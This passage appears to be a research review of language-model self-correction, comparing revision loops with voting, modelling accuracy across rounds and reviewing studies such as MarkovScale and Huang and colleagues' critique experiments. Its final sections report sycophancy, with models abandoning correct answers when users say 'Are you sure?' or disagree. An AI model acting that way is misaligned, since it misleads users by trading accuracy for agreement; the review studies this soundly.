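Every loop ran for a set number of rounds rather than stopping when successive answers agreed. The paper doesn't report how often successive answers matched, so we can't tell how many calls a stopping rule would save or how accurate the matching answers were.

Tian and colleagues also did not compare their loop with a vote that used the same number of tokens. QwQ-32B's four rounds on AIME used about 40,500 tokens per question, almost exactly three times as many as round 1 alone. The fair comparison for its 83.1% score is therefore a vote over three independent answers. They already had 32 round 1 answers to each question, so they could have computed this baseline without calling the model again.

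The method spread anyway. *Scaling Up, Speeding Up* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for faster text generation, includes it with nearly the same prompt as a standard way to use extra computation.

### Revising or voting for the same money

Researchers call re-asking and revision sequential methods because each call depends on the one before, and they call voting a parallel method. A fair comparison gives both kinds of method the same budget, usually counted in generated tokens. The sequential methods compared below carry forward a critique, a summary or the full reasoning, and none uses Tian and colleagues' prompt, so the comparisons are only indirect evidence about re-asking with just the last answer.

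A small experiment in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether the old answer helps. A model judged its own answer and tried again if it judged the answer wrong. In one version it started from scratch, and in the other the prompt included the first answer and the negative feedback. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, starting from scratch scored 60.0% with a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens and 66.7% with 4,000. The version with the old answer scored 63.3% with both budgets. Each gap is one question out of 30, so the old answer had no detectable effect.

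Iacobacci and colleagues also compared four ways to use a nominal 24,000 thinking tokens. The figures are again percentages of questions answered correctly, and each test has 30 questions.

| Model | Test | One long chain | Vote over three | Answer, feedback, revision | Three answers, then a summary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
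| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Voting beat revision in four of the six rows, but it led by six questions out of 180 in total. The best method overall was a mixture, in which the model answered three times independently and a further call read all three answers and wrote a final one.

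Larger comparisons favour voting more clearly. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) kept the full reasoning in the prompt and prompted models to continue 40 times with "Wait" or "Alternatively". On 90 AIME questions, an early version of QwQ got steadily worse, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved until around 10,000 tokens and then stopped benefiting. For the same number of tokens, independent samples were much more likely to include a correct answer. The revisions turned wrong answers into right ones less than 10% of the time. The models kept their original wrong answer in 32% to 72% of cases, many of which an agreement rule would have accepted.

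*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Repeatedly asking the model to think more lengthened its reasoning from 385 tokens to 16,000 and lowered its accuracy by 11.8%. Using the same 16,000 tokens for parallel attempts instead raised accuracy by 10.1%.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) is the most careful test of critique loops. Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method used, including its critiques, and compared it with a vote that used the same number. The models were small Qwen2.5 models without long reasoning, and the tests were 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse, though only two of those results held after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine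 and a loop that forced the model to reflect and retry scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote.

In the normal version of that second method, called Reflexion, the model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged every answer correct, so the loop always ended after one attempt. An agreement rule always requires a second attempt, but if the model always repeated itself, the rule would also return the first answer.

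### Where revision comes out ahead

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) makes the strongest claim for sequential methods. It tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the parallel version, the attempts were independent. In the sequential version, each attempt continued from the earlier reasoning, with an instruction to review it for gaps and errors, and a vote combined the answers. The sequential version won in 43 of 45 settings, tied in one and lost in one. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% sequentially and 30.0% in parallel.

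A gap that large probably has more to do with the token limit than with revision. QwQ-32B needed over 13,000 tokens for a typical AIME question, so a model that writes at similar length would often reach the 4,096-token limit before it had an answer. Independent attempts would all run out, while a sequential attempt can continue from where the last one stopped. The parallel scores fit this explanation, since Qwen3-235B got 43.3% on AIME 2024 with three attempts and 40.0% with nine. The gaps were also only 1 to 3 points for four of the five models on GPQA-Diamond with six attempts.

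The paper also has smaller problems. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and some of the figures don't match. In one table, GPT-OSS-120B scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six sequential attempts, but in another, no way of combining those attempts scores above 56.7%, the same as the parallel score. Sharma and Chopra also recommend giving more weight to answers whose tokens the model assigned high probabilities. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

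On hard questions, longer reasoning can still help more than extra votes. In *L1* (2025), which trained a model to write to a requested length, one longer chain almost always beat a vote over shorter ones using the same compute. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) has a model reason, summarize its progress and continue from the summary, which passes on partial progress that a bare final answer can't. On olympiad questions, a 4-billion-parameter model using 256,000 tokens this way clearly beat a vote over 16 chains of 16,000 tokens each.

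In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that revision itself can beat independent attempts. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs, check them and repair them, with rewards based on whether each program passed its tests. At run time the model had no test results and relied on its own judgment of whether each program was correct. On 456 hard programming problems, a single attempt solved about 34%. At 160,000 tokens per problem, checking and repairing solved about 49%, while independent attempts ranked by the same checker solved about 45%. Repairing levelled off at around 55%, but 16 separate repair loops together reached 61%, using an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

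This differs from re-asking in that the model was specially trained to spot and fix errors, and it revised a program only after finding a fault. Zhang and colleagues also prefer the earlier version when two versions score equally, because a wrong verdict can lead the model to break a working program.

### Loops that get stuck, and what 2026 models gain

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) examines why long loops stop improving. It defines an attractor as a set of answers that the loop is unlikely to leave once it enters. Across 27 combinations of method, model and test, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within four rounds. Which attractor a run reaches is partly luck. In 15.4% of cases where two runs on the same question both entered attractors, exactly one of the runs was in an attractor with only wrong answers.

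With GPT-OSS-120B alone, 60 sequential rounds did not consistently find more correct answers than 60 independent attempts. Picking one of three models at random for each call did find more in almost every case, since an answer that one model keeps returning to may not be an attractor for another. But the mixture also switched away from correct answers more often, so its final accuracy was no better. To improve accuracy, Rance and colleagues had to shift gradually towards the strongest model. This added 2.2 points on one olympiad test, in a loop that works on several answers at once.

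*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods' costs in dollars on recent models. The table shows its results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 competition problems, with one answer from Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5 for reference.

| Method | Correct out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
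| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote over three | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, picks the best of three | 52 | $0.176 |
| Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision gained the least here, but it also cost less than the other two methods. All three cost about the same per additional correct answer, between $1.25 and $1.40. In one of revision's two gains, the first attempt had produced no answer, so a simple retry might have fixed it too. Qwen3-Next-80B, the other model that Yang and colleagues tested with revision, went from 31 correct answers to 30.

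At DeepSeek's peak prices, a single answer from Opus 5.5 was cheaper and more accurate than a vote over three answers from Flash. Off-peak prices are about half as high, so the vote then costs less, at $0.072 per problem, but it still gets seven fewer problems right.

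## How accuracy changes from round to round

QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME rose less with each further round. A simple probability model accounts for this slowdown, predicts where accuracy will settle, and explains how the same loop can raise accuracy on one test and lower it on another.

### Two rates and where they lead

The model tracks only whether each answer is correct. The keep rate *r* is the probability that a correct answer is still correct after one more round, and the correction rate *c* is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If the current accuracy is *A*, a fraction *r* of the correct answers survives the next round, and a fraction *c* of the remaining 1 − *A* becomes correct. Adding the two, as the law of total probability allows, gives

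next accuracy = *r* × *A* + *c* × (1 − *A*).

Suppose *r* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.20, and the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly in round 1. In round 2, it changes 5% of the 600 correct answers to wrong ones, which is 30, and corrects 20% of the 400 wrong answers, which is 80. Accuracy rises to 65%, and another round raises it to about 69%. If the model instead answers 900 questions correctly in round 1, it changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones in round 2 and corrects only 20, so accuracy falls to 87.5%.

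Somewhere in between, the losses and repairs cancel out. Setting the next accuracy equal to the current one gives that level, *L*:

*L* = *c* / (1 − *r* + *c*).

Here it is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. Each round multiplies the distance from *L* by *r* − *c*, so after *t* further rounds the accuracy is

*A*ₜ = *L* − (*r* − *c*)ᵗ × (*L* − *A*₀),

where *A*₀ is the accuracy of round 1. In the example *r* − *c* is 0.75, so each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and it takes eight rounds to close 90% of it.

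The difference *r* − *c* measures how much the next answer depends on whether the last one was right. If the two rates are equal, accuracy reaches *L* in one round and stays there. If *r* is smaller than *c*, accuracy alternates above and below *L* from round to round.

In this model, each gain is also the previous gain multiplied by *r* − *c*. For QwQ-32B, that factor was about 0.4, which would put *L* at about 83.3%, with *r* near 0.9 and *c* near 0.5. It reached 83.1% in round 4, so further rounds would have added about 0.2 points in total. This estimate is rough because gains this small are noisy.

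Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They call *r* the confidence level and *c* the critique score, terms from the same group's *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They write α for *r* − *c* and Upp for *L*. Upp stands for upper bound, although *L* is a lower bound when accuracy starts above it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, use *a* for 1 − *r*, *b* for *c* and λ for *r* − *c*. Other papers report 1 − *r* as a rate of harm, corruption or degradation.

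### Why the starting accuracy matters so much

A round raises accuracy only if *c* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *A* / (1 − *A*). Reitich points out in *Correction and Corruption* (2026) that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, *c* has to be more than 3 times the share of correct answers that the round breaks, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A round that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers at 95% accuracy therefore lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong answer.

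Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open models over one revision in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. The table gives six of the results as percentages, with *L* calculated from the two rates. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

| Model | Test | Round 1 | *r* | *c* | Round 2 | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
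| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8 | 98.6 | 20.7 | 87.6 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3 | 94.6 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4 | 80.9 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 96.7 | 40.1 | 77.8 | 92.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2 | 96.6 | 26.5 | 71.5 | 88.6 |

On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy while Olmo gained. Almost 90% of the Llama model's answers were already correct, and it changed 5.4% of those to wrong ones. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained more than 25 points, because only 17.4% of its answers were correct at the start. That starting accuracy is suspiciously low, given that the older Llama 3 8B scored 76.6% in Pal and colleagues' tests.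 The prompt or the answer extraction is a more likely cause than the model's ability, so much of the gain may not carry over to a better first prompt.

So with fixed rates, the same loop raises accuracy on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. Over ten turns of follow-ups such as "Think again", the model's accuracy on MathQA, a set of five-option maths questions, fell from about 31%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the much harder Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 10% to 12%. The rise isn't good evidence of self-correction because, as He and colleagues suggest, a model that replaces a wrong guess with a new one will sometimes land on the right option.

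Real rates also vary with difficulty, and a model may rarely give up a correct answer to an easy question. Progressive hints raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 points, from a starting point of 94.9%. The share of wrong answers that the loop corrected must therefore have been at least about 19 times the share of correct answers that it made wrong.

Accuracy before and after a revision isn't enough to determine the two rates, *r* and *c*. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183. The revision might have made eight correct answers wrong and repaired none, or made 17 wrong and repaired all nine that were originally wrong. Measuring the rates requires a record of how each answer changed.

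### Predicting five rounds from one

Yang and colleagues measured *r*, *c* and the starting accuracy from a single revision, used the formula to predict the accuracy curve, and then ran five revisions to check the prediction. They asked the same question again rather than requesting a critique, and averaged over five samples per question. The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its eight datasets included GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, BoolQ and a set of programming problems.

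The predicted and measured curves were close, and accuracy approached *L* without passing it. This is good evidence for the model, because most of the measured curve came after the round used to calculate the rates. But Yang and colleagues judged the fit from plots and didn't report an overall error. They also ran only some of the 64 combinations of language model and dataset, mainly all eight datasets with GLM4-9B and all eight language models on BoolQ.

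On multiple-choice questions, they estimated the rates from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. To find *c*, they fed in each wrong option in turn and weighted the resulting chance of a correction by how likely the model was to pick that option at first. Their printed formula leaves out a division by the total probability of the wrong options. If the model is wrong 20% of the time and corrects half of its errors, it gives 0.1 instead of 0.5. This may be only a misprint, but anyone reusing the formula will need to restore the division.

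Yang and colleagues also checked three consequences of the theory:

- The final accuracy should not depend on the starting accuracy. They set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by choosing which first answers to feed in, and all six curves ended at the same value.
- A smaller *r* − *c* should bring faster convergence. Llama3-8B had a smaller difference than Qwen2.5-7B and got closer to its limit in five rounds.
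- If the loop never breaks a correct answer, so that *r* = 1, accuracy should follow 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ(1 − *A*₀) and approach 100%. They produced this case with oracle labels. The measured curves again matched the prediction and passed the ordinary limit.

With *c* = 0.20 and a starting accuracy of 60%, the third formula gives 87% after five revisions and 96% after ten. But accuracy can reach 100% only if the model has some chance of correcting every wrong answer, because an oracle that signals when to stop doesn't help on a question the model never gets right.

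He and colleagues tested the same model over longer conversations. They estimated the rates on 80% of the questions and used them to simulate accuracy on the other 20%. On MathQA with "Think again", the simulated accuracy at turn ten was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The long-run forecasts are less convincing. For Gemini with "Are you sure?", the predicted limit is 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy in ten turns was 36.4%, so the forecast extends well beyond the data. With "You are wrong", GPT-4.1-nano fell to 19.1%, below its predicted limit of 21.8%. That could be noise or overshoot, which the model predicts when *r* is smaller than *c*.

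### MarkovScale: when to revise and when to stop

MarkovScale uses the two-state model to decide how long to revise each question. It needs an estimate of *p*₀, the chance that the first answer is correct. If *p*₀ is at or above *L*, revision is expected to lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the system returns the first answer. With the rates from the example above, it would keep the first answer if *p*₀ were 90% and revise it if *p*₀ were 60%. Wang and colleagues add a margin to *L* to allow for errors in the model, which makes the system revise slightly more often.

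For the questions it revises, the system looks for the fewest rounds that bring the chance of a correct answer up to a target τ. Solving the accuracy formula for *t* gives

*t* = log[(*L* − τ) / (*L* − *p*₀)] / log(*r* − *c*), rounded up.

With *L* = 0.80, *r* − *c* = 0.75, *p*₀ = 0.60 and a target of 0.75, the formula gives 4.8, so the loop needs five revisions. The loop can never reach a target of 0.85, because that is above *L*. The formula is useful only when *p*₀ is below the target and the target is below *L*. The paper's appendix is wrong that there is no solution when *p*₀ is between the target and *L*, because the first answer already meets the target.

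Nobody knows *p*₀, *r* or *c* for a new question, so Wang and colleagues train small neural networks to predict them from the language model's internal representation of the question. The predictions of *r* and *c* for single questions were too unstable to use, so they average those predictions over each dataset and let only *p*₀ vary between questions.

As the loop runs, a separate verifier model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the system uses the scores to update *p*₀. It treats a predicted 70% chance as a tally of seven correct answers and three wrong ones, and a score of 0.9 changes the tally to 7.9 and 3.1. This is a little inconsistent, because scores from later rounds count as evidence about the first answer even though the chance of being correct is assumed to change each round. A variant without trained predictors starts every question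 with a tally of nine correct and one wrong, but it still needs the verifier.

The table shows accuracy with at most eight rounds or samples per question. Best-of-eight uses the same verifier to pick one of eight independent answers. AMC 2023 is a set of competition problems easier than those in AIME.

| Model | Test | One answer | Multi-round Thinking | Vote | Best-of-eight | MarkovScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
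| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| | GSM8K | 87.0 | 88.4 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| | AMC 2023 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| | GSM8K | 94.8 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
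| | AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| | AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 87.5 |

MarkovScale beat Multi-round Thinking in nine of these ten rows and tied in the other. It often used far fewer tokens. On MATH-500 with QwQ-32B, it averaged about 11,100 tokens per question, compared with about 30,400 for Multi-round Thinking. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the third model in the study, it saved almost no tokens on the same test.

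Best-of-eight is a fairer comparison for MarkovScale than Multi-round Thinking, because it also uses the verifier. MarkovScale scored higher than best-of-eight in four rows, lower in four and the same in two. Much of its advantage over Multi-round Thinking may therefore come from the extra information about which answers are right.

The ablation, in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system, doesn't establish where the gain comes from. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing either the skip rule or the stopping rule left accuracy unchanged on all five tests, while removing both lowered it to the level of Multi-round Thinking. It is odd that two such different rules each give the full gain, and the paper doesn't explain why. The full system also scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 in the ablation but 70.0% in the main results, with the same model and limit.

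Wang and colleagues report that *L* predicted the accuracy that plain re-asking settled at with an average error of 2.88 points over five tests. This is weaker evidence for the model behind the formula if the rates come from the same long runs. Over many rounds, about as many answers turn wrong as turn right, so *c* / (1 − *r* + *c*) is close to the average accuracy even if that model is wrong. Yang and colleagues' forecasts from a single revision are a stronger test.

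Zhang tested another way to decide in advance which answers to revise, using classifiers that saw features of the first answer such as its confidence. The results, which Zhang treats as exploratory, were mixed:

- With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%.
- With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, selection added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising everything.
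- With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier left it at 56.1%.

A skip rule can therefore throw away a large gain if its estimates are poor.

### What the two-state model leaves out

The model's biggest weakness is that it averages over questions that behave differently. For example, a test might have equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On the easy ones, the language model starts at 80%, never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, and corrects half of its errors each round. On the hard ones, it starts at 40%, gets a fifth of its correct answers wrong each round, and never corrects an error. Overall accuracy starts at 60% and rises to 61% after one revision. The pooled rates from that revision are *r* = 0.93 and *c* = 0.125, which predict a steady rise towards 65%. Accuracy instead falls to 56% after five revisions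 and ends at 50%.

The rates for each kind of question stay constant in this example, but the pooled *c* falls from 0.125 to 0.064 by the second revision. The loop soon repairs the easy errors, so most of the remaining wrong answers are ones it can't fix. Accuracy peaks and then declines only because the different kinds of question are pooled. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, object that Yang and colleagues' theory cannot describe accuracy that peaks and then falls, and treat constant rates only as a local approximation.

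Real questions differ this much. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the two-state model to each question separately. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check and revise its solutions for 80 rounds, with 64 runs per question. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on AIME 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% on AIME 2025. Among nine questions that the reasoning model could not solve by voting, accuracy rose from 18% to 80% on one, from 6% to 65% on another, and from 0% to 25% on a third, where it was still rising at the end. On four others it stayed below 7%.

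Even if accuracy levels off below 50%, a vote across many runs can still produce the right answer. Accuracy on two of Liu and colleagues' questions ended at 20% and 25%, and voting produced the right answer to both.

Little direct evidence supports constant rates. Yang and colleagues show *r* and *c* staying nearly level over several rounds, but only for Llama3-8B. Their test with different starting accuracies doesn't add support, because the curves would also meet if every question had its own limit. Still, their measured curves stayed close to the predictions for five rounds, so the mixtures in those datasets were probably milder than the invented one.

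*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found a clearer difference between models. DeepSeek's correction rate reached 20% after one round of reflection and then levelled off, while GPT-3.5's and Claude's rose through the third round to 68% and 61%. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which are easier to fix on a second look, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's.

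Rates measured on one set of questions can also predict accuracy poorly on another. Reitich found that pooled rates predicted accuracy well on new arithmetic problems of the same kind, but could fail when the mix of simple and complex problems changed. Using separate rates for each level of complexity reduced the average error.

The two-state model also gives every wrong answer the same chance of being corrected, although some wrong hints are easier to correct than others. In the carrot problem from Zheng and colleagues, the language model answered correctly after a wrong hint of 100 but repeated a wrong hint of 0.

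Finally, the derivation assumes that the next answer depends only on the last one. Multi-round Thinking satisfies this assumption, but progressive hints do not. In the relay problem, the latest hint was −2 in both round 2 and round 4, yet the answers differed because the list of hints had grown. The conversations that He and colleagues studied also built up a history, and the two-state model still followed their average accuracy fairly well, so it can be a useful summary even where the assumption fails.

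At temperature 0, if the prompt contains only the last answer, an answer that repeats once will repeat in every later round. The chance of correcting a repeated wrong answer is therefore zero, whatever *c* was in the first revision. Yang and colleagues avoided this by sampling. They also ran every loop for a fixed number of rounds. Stopping at the first match instead returns only answers that repeated, which may be right more or less often than the average answer.

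Both rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on GSM8K, Llama3-8B's limit dropped below its starting accuracy, and its accuracy fell closer to that limit with each further round.

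## When a request to review the answer makes it worse

Huang and colleagues had already found damage similar to that caused by asking "Are you sure?" in October 2023, when they re-examined the gains reported in that spring's critique papers. Their paper changed how researchers test self-correction, mainly because it explained where those gains came from.

### Reviews with and without an answer key

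Huang and colleagues used the critique loop, in which the model answers, reviews its answer and answers again. They allowed up to two revisions, so a full run took five calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, and 100 from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts from memory. To save money, they tested the other models on 200 random questions per test, or 100 for HotpotQA.

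The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the script used oracle labels to decide when to stop.

| Model | Test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Stopped by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
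| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without labels, accuracy ends lower than it started in all ten rows. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, such as GPT-4 Turbo's losses of three and two questions out of 200. But GPT-4 lost a net 13 of its 191 correct GSM8K answers, and Llama-2 lost about 40% of its correct answers on the same test. The results are therefore better evidence that reviewing didn't help these models than that it always hurts.

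In one published failure, the question was about a man who eats two yogurts a day, when four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. The next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, so it reported a mistake in the calculation and gave a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. They add that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a request to find problems can push a model towards one of them. They also argue that a good first prompt should already produce the model's best answer, and that a request for review can only pull the model away from it. This argument is too strong, because voting over several sampled answers does better than taking a single one.

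With the labels, reviewing raises accuracy instead of lowering it, because the loop ends once an answer is correct. The keep rate is therefore 1, however bad the reviews are. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 corrected about 35% of its errors on GSM8K within two revisions. Without the labels, the same prompts gave an accuracy 9.6 points lower, because the model could also change answers that were already right.

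### Gains that came from extra calls or a poor first prompt

Other earlier claims rested on unequal comparisons. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues ran a published version with three copies of GPT-3.5 on the whole GSM8K test set, rather than the 100 questions used in the original experiment. Two rounds of debate used nine responses per question and scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine independent answers.

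A debate opens with three independent answers, and a vote over three answers scored 82.5%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. The debate's six later responses therefore added about half a point to what a vote at the start would have given.

Revision can also look useful when the first prompt is weak. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on writing a passage that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. Their first prompt didn't clearly say that every concept had to appear, but the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. Coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0% over seven calls because the feedback made the requirement clear. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% after a single call and fell to 75.1% after the original revision steps.

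### Asking for faults or asking for a check

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA with Kim and colleagues' fault-finding prompt, and tried three more neutral requests on the other two models. Each cell below gives accuracy after one revision and after two.

| Request for review | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, CommonSenseQA |
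|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| The answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0, 90.0 | 81.5, 83.0 | 43.5, 36.5 | 37.5, 36.5 |
| Decide whether it is correct; if wrong, find the problems | 90.0, 90.0 | 74.5, 81.0 | 46.5, 30.5 | 26.0, 37.0 |
| Verify whether it is correct and explain | 91.0, 91.0 | 81.5, 83.5 | 58.0, 41.5 | 24.0, 43.0 |

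After two revisions, the request to verify and explain did the least damage in all four columns, although it never beat the first answer. But after one revision, it was the worst of the three wordings for Llama-2 on CommonSenseQA, at 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy then recovered to 43%, perhaps because the second review changed many answers back to the original ones.

Neutral wording therefore reduces the harm without removing it. Llama-2 did badly with every version.

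### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, replaced the review with a brief challenge. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. If the reply contains no clear decision, another message asks for a final answer. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, using greedy decoding. They left out any combination of model and task where the first answers were less than 5 points better than guessing.

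On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. Averaging over the models in the paper's table gives about 44% and 16 points, so the reported figures probably use a different weighting. The wording of the request made a large difference.

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
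| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| A linguistics PhD disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
| The user's teacher said it was wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |

Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" more than doubled the share of right answers that the models gave up. Plain disagreement did slightly more damage than either claim of authority, so the disagreement itself seems to matter more than who expresses it. Laban and colleagues, however, take the results as confirmation that claims of authority work.

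The models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but the difference was too small to prevent a drop in accuracy. Even if every changed wrong answer became right, the rates for "Are you sure?" mean that the challenge would lower accuracy for any model that started above about 59%, as most of them did.

The models also differed widely. Claude 1.3 changed 62% of its answers and lost 35 points, while GPT-4 changed 13% and lost 6. Laban and colleagues attribute the effect to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe. Training on human preferences can encourage sycophancy if raters prefer agreement.

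### How newer models respond to doubt

Some later models still have this problem. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four models with two challenges to their answers on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
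| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers when the prompt expressed doubt, but only 30 when it flatly contradicted them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept almost all of its correct answers under doubt but abandoned 93 of 131 under contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro barely changed its answers in either case. Saadat and Nemzer don't report the models' reasoning settings, which could account for part of the differences, so the differences may not be fixed traits of the models.

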